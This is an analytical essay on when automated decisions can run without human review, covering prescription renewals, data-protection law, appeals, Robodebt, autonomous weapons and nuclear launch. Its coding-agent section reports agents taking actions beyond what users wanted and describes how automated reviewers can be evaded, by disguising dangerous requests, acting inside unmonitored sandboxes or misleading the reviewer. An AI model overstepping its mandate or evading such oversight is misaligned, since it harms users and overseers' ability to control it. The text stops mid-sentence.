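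State and federal law don't technically allow an AI system to refill prescriptions without a human. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped. But by October 2026 the state's experiment had added three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

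Doctors were still reviewing the decisions of Doctronic's AI when the company released its early results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Acting alone, the AI would have approved about six or seven in every 100 requests against a doctor's judgment.

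Doctors disagree with one another too, so a reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't always mean that a patient was in danger. Agreement doesn't prove that the AI was right, especially because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and could see the AI's recommendations. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if its reviewers judged each request before seeing the AI's answer and if the results separated harmless disagreements from dangerous ones.

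The AI may also lack information that a patient's own doctor has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records, and assesses the benefits relative to the information doctors normally have when renewing a prescription. That comparison is fair, because a busy doctor may approve a renewal after a glance. But kidney damage could make a familiar drug dangerous, and a patient answering the AI's questions may not know that a recent blood test showing the damage matters.

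Even if the first 250 cases had all gone perfectly, the rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%. The 250 patients also average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, so doctors could easily miss a mistake that affects only one drug. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1% for each drug, doctors would have to check about 300 renewals of each, or 57,600 in all, without finding a serious mistake. Utah could reduce that number by grouping drugs with similar risks, and it could let the AI renew the most common and least dangerous drugs first while doctors keep checking the rest.

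## Routine administrative and digital decisions without a reviewer

Utah had to waive rules before software could renew prescriptions alone. Far more decisions are made in offices and on websites than in clinics, and software already handles many of them without a reviewer. For example, it blocks card payments, pays small insurance claims and takes down posts. Anyone who removes the reviewer from such decisions needs another way to catch mistakes.

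### When the law allows it

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of its own GDPR replaced it. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the UK moved from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

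| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Decisions using ordinary data | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | No special justification needed for automating |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | One of the exceptions, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authorisation |
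| What the person can ask for | A human, a chance to give her side, and a way to contest the result (if a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards) | The same, and information about the decision |

A British employer can now let software reject job applicants based on their qualifications, as long as the employer tells them about the decision and gives them a way to reach a person. An EU employer would need an exception to the EU's restrictions on automated decisions, and consent is a weak basis because an applicant can hardly refuse it. Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls the British change a significant departure from the EU's approach. Stricter rules would apply if the British employer's software also used applicants' health records.

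The EU may loosen its rule too. At present, an online lender may struggle to show that automated loan decisions are "necessary" for the contract if its staff could assess applications by hand. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the article's structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from April 2026, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps that structure but adds that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would settle the lender's problem. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current Article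 22 still applies.

Both systems depend heavily on the person affected, although the EU's prohibition protects an applicant even if she doesn't know about it. The UK's safeguards help her only if she asks for a human to review the decision.

### Approving by machine and refusing by hand

A common compromise is to let software approve requests but leave refusals to a person. Lemonade, an American insurer whose software pays some claims within seconds, said in 2021 that it never let AI reject a claim. In health insurance, California has since January 2025 allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on the grounds that a patient doesn't need it. For benefits, the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that an automated system pass unusual cases to a person, such as that of a claimant whose income records conflict with what she declared.

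Letting software approve claims but requiring a person to refuse them makes sense for an insurer. Wrong approvals cost the insurer money, so it has good reason to look for them, but it has less reason to look for wrong refusals, which save it money. A lender, however, may profit from the interest and late fees on a loan that the borrower can't afford, and a rule that covers only refusals wouldn't protect that borrower.

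Wrongly approving benefits also harms the people who receive them. A family overpaid by €200 a month for a year will owe €2,400 when the office finds out, and has probably spent the money. The office should therefore check a sample of approvals, even though recipients rarely complain about them.

Making a person responsible for refusals also doesn't guarantee that she considers them. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. California's law would forbid software from making such refusals alone, but it sets no minimum time for a doctor's review.

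A more careful reviewer has another difficulty, because the cases she sees already look doubtful. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them invalid. Its software approves 8,500, including 100 invalid ones, and refers the other 1,500 to her. Of those, 900 are invalid and 600 valid. If she refuses them all, she will be right 60% of the time, and 600 people will wrongly be denied payment.

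She may also count the same evidence twice, like the doctor who treats an AI's agreement as an independent opinion. If she notices that a claimant's declared income doesn't match his tax record, she will feel more certain that the claim is invalid, even if that mismatch is the reason the software referred the claim.

The office could reduce this problem by adding 300 randomly chosen approved claims to her 1,500 without telling her which are which. She could no longer assume that every file has something wrong with it. The office could also use the extra claims to check the approvals, since there is about a 97% chance that they would include at least one of the 100 invalid claims the software approved.

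A referral can also do harm before anyone refuses anything. Under Medicaid, the American health cover for people on low incomes, states must renew people's cover from existing records where possible, and otherwise ask them for information before ending it. In 2023 the federal government found that systems in about 30 states were assessing households as a whole, although children often qualify at higher incomes than their parents. If a parent no longer qualified, the system didn't renew the children's cover either. The family received a form, and if nobody returned it, the children could lose cover they were still entitled to. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, got their cover back. Nobody had decided that these children were ineligible, so a rule requiring a human to make refusals might not have helped them.

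### A person only if someone complains

Another compromise is to automate refusals too, and have a person review a decision only when somebody objects. The EU's Digital Services Act takes this approach to content moderation. When an online platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it must give reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Small platforms are generally exempt from the complaints rule.

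People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. This partly solves the problem of wrong approvals, since someone harmed by a post has a reason to challenge the decision to keep it. When a loan or benefit is wrongly approved, there is rarely anyone with such a reason to challenge it.

But the rule places a heavy burden on users, as Green warned about appeals in general. They have to notice the decision, understand it well enough to dispute it and think a complaint is worth the trouble. A shopkeeper whose advertisement disappears on the morning of a sale gains little from winning a week later. Crick adds that a general description of the system may not explain what happened in a person's own case.

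Suppose 80% of the people who receive a wrong decision notice it, 20% of those complain, and 75% of the complaints succeed. The process then corrects

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 12%

of the wrong decisions. Even perfect reviewers would raise this only to 16%, because most people never reach them.

Figures on American health insurance suggest that real appeals can work much like this. According to the health research organisation KFF, private Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but 81.7% of appeals at least partly succeeded, so appeals changed fewer than one in ten refusals.

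The refusals that nobody appealed were probably right more often than those that were appealed, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, and KFF's figures cover decisions by people as well as by software. Still, if just a fifth of the unappealed refusals were wrong, about 565,000 people would have been wrongly refused without appealing, compared with roughly 306,000 whose appeals succeeded.

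A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a system works. People who are ill, short of time or unsure of the language are likely to be among those who don't appeal, and they may have unusual records that software misreads. An organisation can check for missed errors by having someone review a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If the sample contains many mistakes, waiting for complaints isn't enough.

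### When customers do the checking

Card-fraud filters have a better check. If a filter blocks a payment, the bank can message the customer, who knows whether she made it. Nobody could approve each payment, because the filter has to decide while the customer is standing at the till.

In a hypothetical million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. A fraud filter blocks 800 of these and 4,000 genuine payments, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. That error rate would be terrible for a system that ends people's benefits, but most customers can correct a mistaken block within a minute. A reviewer at the bank would do worse than the customers because she doesn't know whether one of them is on holiday in Lisbon. Customers can check their statements for the 200 frauds the filter missed, and EU law generally limits their loss from a stolen card to €50 unless they were grossly negligent.

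Spam folders let recipients correct a filter in much the same way. Both arrangements fail when the person can't respond or doesn't know the truth. A traveller without a phone signal can't confirm her payment. Somebody who believes a fraudster works for her bank will confirm a payment she should have stopped, so a bank needs a different check for this kind of fraud, such as a delay before large transfers to new accounts.

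### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all of the checking. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need almost 24 years to read it.

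Nobody has to review the proof, because it is written in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step of a mathematical argument. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects invalid arguments however persuasive they are, and its checks are as strict after a million lines as at the start.

People still have to check that the computer proved the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It states that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every input where the function equals zero has real part ½. If someone had defined the function wrongly, Lean could have accepted a flawless proof of a different claim. Lean can also list the axioms the proof uses, and people need to confirm that they are all standard. These checks require reading a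 few pages rather than 17 million lines.

They also have to trust the checker, which could contain a bug. Running other, separately written checkers makes it much less likely that a bug let a mistake through. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the communities that maintain the Lean language and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines. Mathematicians can now know that the hypothesis is true without reading the proof, though they may still want to read it to understand why.

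The case for removing the reviewer is probably strongest when there is an exact statement of what counts as a right answer. Software engineers can sometimes write one, for example that a program never reads outside its own memory, but nobody can do so for whether a job applicant would make a good colleague.

### Agents that ask for permission

Coding agents have no such exact standard, so their developers at first had the agents stop and ask users for approval before running a command that could do damage. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

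Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request, since an agreement rate can't show whether they read the requests they approve. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

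Anthropic has replaced most of these requests with an automated check by a separate model, which assesses each risky action. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 commands that it missed, so using both would have caught just under 90%. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but a gap this large is unlikely to disappear in ordinary use.

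Figures from real use are less reliable. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI made a similar change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical set of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. Instead, a second agent reviewed them, approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user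 after the other three, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

Those numbers measure how much time the check saves, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. In tests with invented cases, OpenAI's reviewing agent stopped 90.3% of actions that went further than the user wanted. Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped while working for the company's own staff. An early version of its check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared project.

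The early version caught 83% of bad actions and blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. By the override test, such a reviewer is worth having if more than about one action in 200 is bad. Dangerous actions are surely rarer than that, but missing one can do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. After a wrong block, the agent usually tries another way, while a missed action could delete a company's database.

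An automated reviewer can also lose its independence if it relies on the account given by the agent it is supposed to check. Anthropic's check therefore sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could get past OpenAI's check by making a dangerous request look harmless, or by doing its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. They also found cases in which people and automated attacks misled the reviewer into approving commands.

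Users still make some decisions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking users for approval, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. This suggests that an overseer's attention is better spent on a few choices she understands than on hundreds of small requests, although users may just have stronger opinions about plans.

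### Robodebt

Anthropic compared its check with human review before making the check the default, but Australia's government made no such comparison before launching the Robodebt scheme. The scheme used a simple fixed rule, so an unpredictable AI model did not cause its failure.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records often show only what she earned over a longer period, sometimes a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as her actual income.

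Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system will calculate that she was overpaid by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, and will demand A$5,200. A 10% penalty brings this to A$5,720, although she owes nothing. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

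Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only started an inquiry. Staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, reviewed them, contacted each person and, if necessary, asked their employer for details. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

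In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. Soon it was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff used to review in a year. People who had moved house or thought their dealings with the department were over didn't reply, and the system then averaged their income and raised a debt. By late January 2017 it had done this to 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

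The department could easily have tested the averaging rule. It already had thousands of files in which staff had established the person's real earnings. Applying the rule to a few hundred of them and comparing the results would have shown how often it produced a debt that did not exist.

Checking each Robodebt calculation would not have helped, because the arithmetic was right. As with a Lean proof of a misstated theorem, the steps were correct but the starting point was wrong. The department's rule didn't match the law, and lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in 2014 that it might not. Robodebt also removed the inquiry that had brought in evidence from the person and her employer.

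Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Some people won at a tribunal because averaging their income couldn't prove that they owed anything. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so others in the same position were unlikely to learn of them.

The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that an average wasn't enough to establish a debt. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion. The commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had hidden the doubts about the scheme's legality, and that the ombudsman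 and other watchdogs had failed to stop the scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments explain in plain language how such decisions work. It also recommended that departments make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated systems. Expert access and audits would probably have done more to stop Robodebt than a better appeals process, because an expert who saw the income-averaging rule could have recognised the mistake before the first letter went out.

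## Decisions kept for humans

Laws, policies and moral convictions keep some decisions with people even when a machine might make fewer mistakes. California, for example, requires a doctor to make any decision to refuse care. Decisions to attack a target, launch a nuclear weapon or send somebody to prison are more serious, and the reasons for leaving each one to a human differ.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists the main objections to weapons that choose their own targets. Such weapons may mistake civilians for fighters, and when they do, it may be impossible to hold anybody responsible. Some people, including the Holy See, also think it wrong for a machine to decide whether a person lives, however good the machine becomes. Better software could answer the objection about error, and clearer duties could answer the one about accountability,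 but neither would answer the objection to a machine making the decision at all.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments say weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". This means that people rather than computers should control decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. For years hardly anyone could say what this required of engineers or generals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

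A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if the relevant facts were different. For example, software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed the condition. It succeeded at the task only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A targeting system could also correctly identify a hundred military buildings and still fail the condition, if it would have picked the same buildings with children inside.

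The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if everyone has been honest, the condition is not met, because no one person understands both.

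On this account, having a person approve each attack is not enough for control, since she might press the button by reflex whenever a light comes on. It may not be necessary either, because a commander who understands a weapon well, and uses it only where it works, could keep control without approving each shot. But she would have to know how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians are nearby, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether her staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently judge all this.

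Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason. The two conditions therefore mainly address accountability and errors caused by misunderstanding a machine. Someone who believes a human should look at each person before killing them will find the conditions too weak.

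### The rules for autonomous weapons

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, uses a looser phrase: commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain systems before development and again before use, but the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

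CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Public reports don't make clear whether the department met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text is the safest guide to the policy.

That text covers weapons but leaves out software that suggests targets to people, who then use ordinary missiles. Much military AI is of this kind. CSIS argues that the whole chain from sensor to strike should count as a weapon system. Even the term "autonomous weapons" is unclear, since Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that different groups use competing definitions.

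Congress may define "appropriate" more precisely. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records could help investigators find out what an operator saw before she approved an attack. The military would also have to log failures and near misses. However, the draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House, which may differ from the June draft.

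International rules are further away. When the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 countries wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. All 128 parties have to agree, and Russia objected. On 21 November, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

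### Can an operator be the main safeguard?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives. When a white van appears, they have to judge whether it is a threat from its route, timing and driver's behavior.

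Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened. Critics say every battle is too new for a model to have learned from, but Santoro replies that new situations are hard for soldiers too. He also thinks doctrine and rules of engagement, not whoever is on duty, should determine how many missed threats are worth one dead civilian.

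He concludes that an operator who knows no more than the system can't be the main safeguard. People should exercise control when they design the system and set its limits. Operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the kinds of target it selects. Everyone in the chain would remain accountable, but to different degrees, so an engineer who hid a known fault would answer for more than one who followed the rules in good faith.

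A disaster in 1988 supports him. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, who were also fighting gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them.

The best reply to Santoro's argument is that operators often have information the system lacks. A clue can be regular enough to model in principle and still be missing from the model in use. A soldier who has just heard by radio that a family is fleeing in a white van has the kind of specific, checkable fact that justifies an override. The argument doesn't apply to her, and the argument also gives an army a reason to supply its operators with separate sources of information.

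Even a poor operator can be worth having if she can only cancel attacks, not start them. Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks, of which 5 are mistakes, and she cancels 40% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the correct ones. She prevents 2 mistakes and lets 9.5 real targets go. By the cost-weighted override test, she does more good than harm if a mistaken attack is more than about five times as bad as a missed target. That may be true of a van on an empty road, but not of one approaching a crowded barracks. Santoro is right that somebody should decide in advance how to weigh these harms, but an army can do so and still give the operator a veto.

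Watching for breakdown has its own weakness, because the watcher has to learn who was in the vans. If mistakes rise from 1% of attacks to 3%, it takes about 100 attacks for the chance of even one mistake to reach 95%, and one mistake wouldn't show that the rate had changed. By then the system may have killed several people wrongly. Some warning signs appear sooner, such as a sudden jump in the number of targets per hour.

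Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss scholars who disagree about this too. Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda in principle, but they reject his assumption that existing procedures will be adequate for future weapons. Their objection applies to Santoro as well. Control through design works only if the people who make the choices understand the system, and Santoro assumes this in much of his argument.

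### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. (This is a partisan newsletter, but it relays an investigation by Bloomberg.)

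The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people can review targets at once and may have prepared some of them long before.

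Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. This evidence doesn't fully support the newsletter's headline, because the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has published no conclusion. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June).

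The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

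The public therefore doesn't know whether Maven suggested the school or merely displayed a target that people had chosen earlier. It also doesn't know who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, or whether they could see a recent image of the building. Amodei's statement describes how the process should work, so it can't show that anyone properly considered this target.

If the officials are right about the old intelligence, the process directly failed the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example themselves, saying that a method for telling whether children are at a target has to give a different answer when they are there. A reviewer who saw only the old images could not have corrected the mistake, as Santoro would predict, but one with a new photograph and a few minutes to study it might have. The military could build this check into the software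 by blocking any strike on a building until somebody has examined an image from the past few days.

### Nuclear launch

The United States and China both say that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima in November 2024. The US government had already gone further in 2022, promising to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. These are political statements rather than treaties, and neither gives the other country a way to check compliance.

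The Senate committee's draft would write part of this into American law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. This omission matters because a president with a few minutes to decide depends almost completely on the warnings and the list of options presented. If AI produces both, the president could make the final decision with little independent judgment.

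A country whose own submarines can survive a nuclear attack doesn't have to answer within minutes, although speed is the usual argument for automating the decision to launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. A country that waits risks losing its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

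The earlier rule for when to override shows how much certainty a quick launch would require. Suppose that launching by mistake is 99 times as bad as losing the land-based missiles by waiting. A country should then launch at once only if the warning is more than 99% likely to be real. Now suppose that false alarms happen once every ten years and real attacks once every thousand. The chance that any one alarm is real is about

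0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

To go from 1% to 99% confidence that an attack is real, the country would need further evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely to appear in a real attack as in a false alarm. These numbers are invented, but false alarms have happened several times and a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country never has. Extra minutes are valuable because they give people time to look for that evidence.

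In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had no better sensor than the machine, but he doubted the report, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. His case counts somewhat against Santoro's view that an operator without a better sensor can't help. But one success doesn't show how reliable people are, and another officer might have passed the alarm on.

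A subtler argument for automation is that it could make leaders less hasty. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But people can provide the same assurance. British prime ministers, for example, leave sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

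The main reason to keep a human in control of nuclear launches is the risk of machine error. This reason is unusually strong because nobody can measure how accurate an automated launch system would be. The 3/*n* rule requires real cases, and there have been none. Accountability is a weaker reason than usual, since few people might be left to hold anyone responsible. Human control also protects only against the machine's mistakes, not against a leader who wants to launch.

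### Sentencing

The EU's AI Act lists AI that helps courts interpret facts and law as high-risk, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision. Unlike most decisions that software already makes, a criminal sentence has no correct answer to compare it with. The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm were predicting misconduct, which either happens or doesn't. A judge choosing between two years in prison and four has to weigh how serious the crime was, what might deter others and whether the offender could reform. Software trained on past sentences can predict what judges would probably decide, but its predictions would also reflect any bias in those sentences.

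Accountability is another reason to leave some decisions to humans. American federal judges must let defendants speak before sentencing them, and must give their reasons for each sentence in open court. An appeals court can then review those reasons. A language model can also write fluent reasons, but they may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

The argument about what the court owes the offender starts from the purpose of punishment. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from other penalties, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. The judge condemns the offender on behalf of a community. If nobody has considered what the offender did, it is hard to say who is condemning him. A related idea appears in a 1976 US Supreme Court decision, which struck down automatic death sentences for murder partly because they treated offenders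 as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

Lawmakers already fix many criminal sentences in advance, which one might raise as an objection. A mandatory minimum applies whatever the judge thinks of the offender, and American courts have mostly accepted such minimums outside capital cases. But people wrote the rule, knew roughly what it would do and can repeal it, which is close to what the tracing condition requires. A model that learned to set sentences from thousands of old cases might have no author in that sense, because nobody decided that a particular fact should add six months.

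Courts also owe people equal treatment, and judges are poor at providing it. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published a study in which 50 federal judges sentenced the same offenders from identical files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. An offender given the twenty-year sentence would have good reason to complain, even though a human chose it.

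Algorithms can reduce this problem without replacing the judge. She could write down a provisional sentence and her reasons, and then see the range of sentences in similar cases. If hers is far outside the range, she would have to explain why or change it. This order protects her judgment from anchoring better than showing her the range first, although the experiments with physicians suggest that some judges would still defer too easily. Software can also search for precedents and check how much time an offender has already served. Deciding where to use risk scores is harder, because a judge who knows that an offender is likely to reoffend may give him a longer sentence for something he hasn't done. A court could limit the scores to questions of prediction, such as which offenders would benefit from supervision after release.

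The case for having a human decide is much weaker for minor offences. An automatic speeding fine carries little condemnation, and a driver who can easily contest it loses little if no judge ever looks at it.

### When keeping the human costs lives

Driving comes closest to a measured example. Judging by Waymo's record, human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death than Waymo's cars did over the same miles, although there are too few deaths to compare separately. Few people believe pedestrians are owed a human driver, so if these figures hold up, it will be hard to justify keeping human drivers.

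The choice is much harder where people do think a human should decide. No comparable figures seem to exist for weapons, so suppose careful tests showed that soldiers killed 10 civilians in every 100 strikes, while an autonomous system killed 6 and hit as many real targets.

Supporters of the system would say that four people would die to preserve a principle. If villagers near the fighting could choose beforehand, most would presumably prefer the lower risk. The people killed are also no better off because a human made the mistake.

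Opponents could reply that what it is permissible to do to a person doesn't depend on numbers alone. A soldier can recognise somebody as a fellow human being, hesitate, or refuse an order, and a machine that kills whoever fits a pattern does none of this. But an artillery crew firing at a map reference from 20 miles away doesn't see its victims either, and most people who object to autonomous weapons accept artillery. With artillery, though, a person has decided to attack that place at that time. If that decision is what matters, a commander who meets the tracing condition might provide it for an autonomous weapon too.

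Opponents have a more practical reply as well. The comparison assumes that the number of strikes stays the same, but a weapon that puts no soldiers at risk and seems precise may tempt governments to use force more often:

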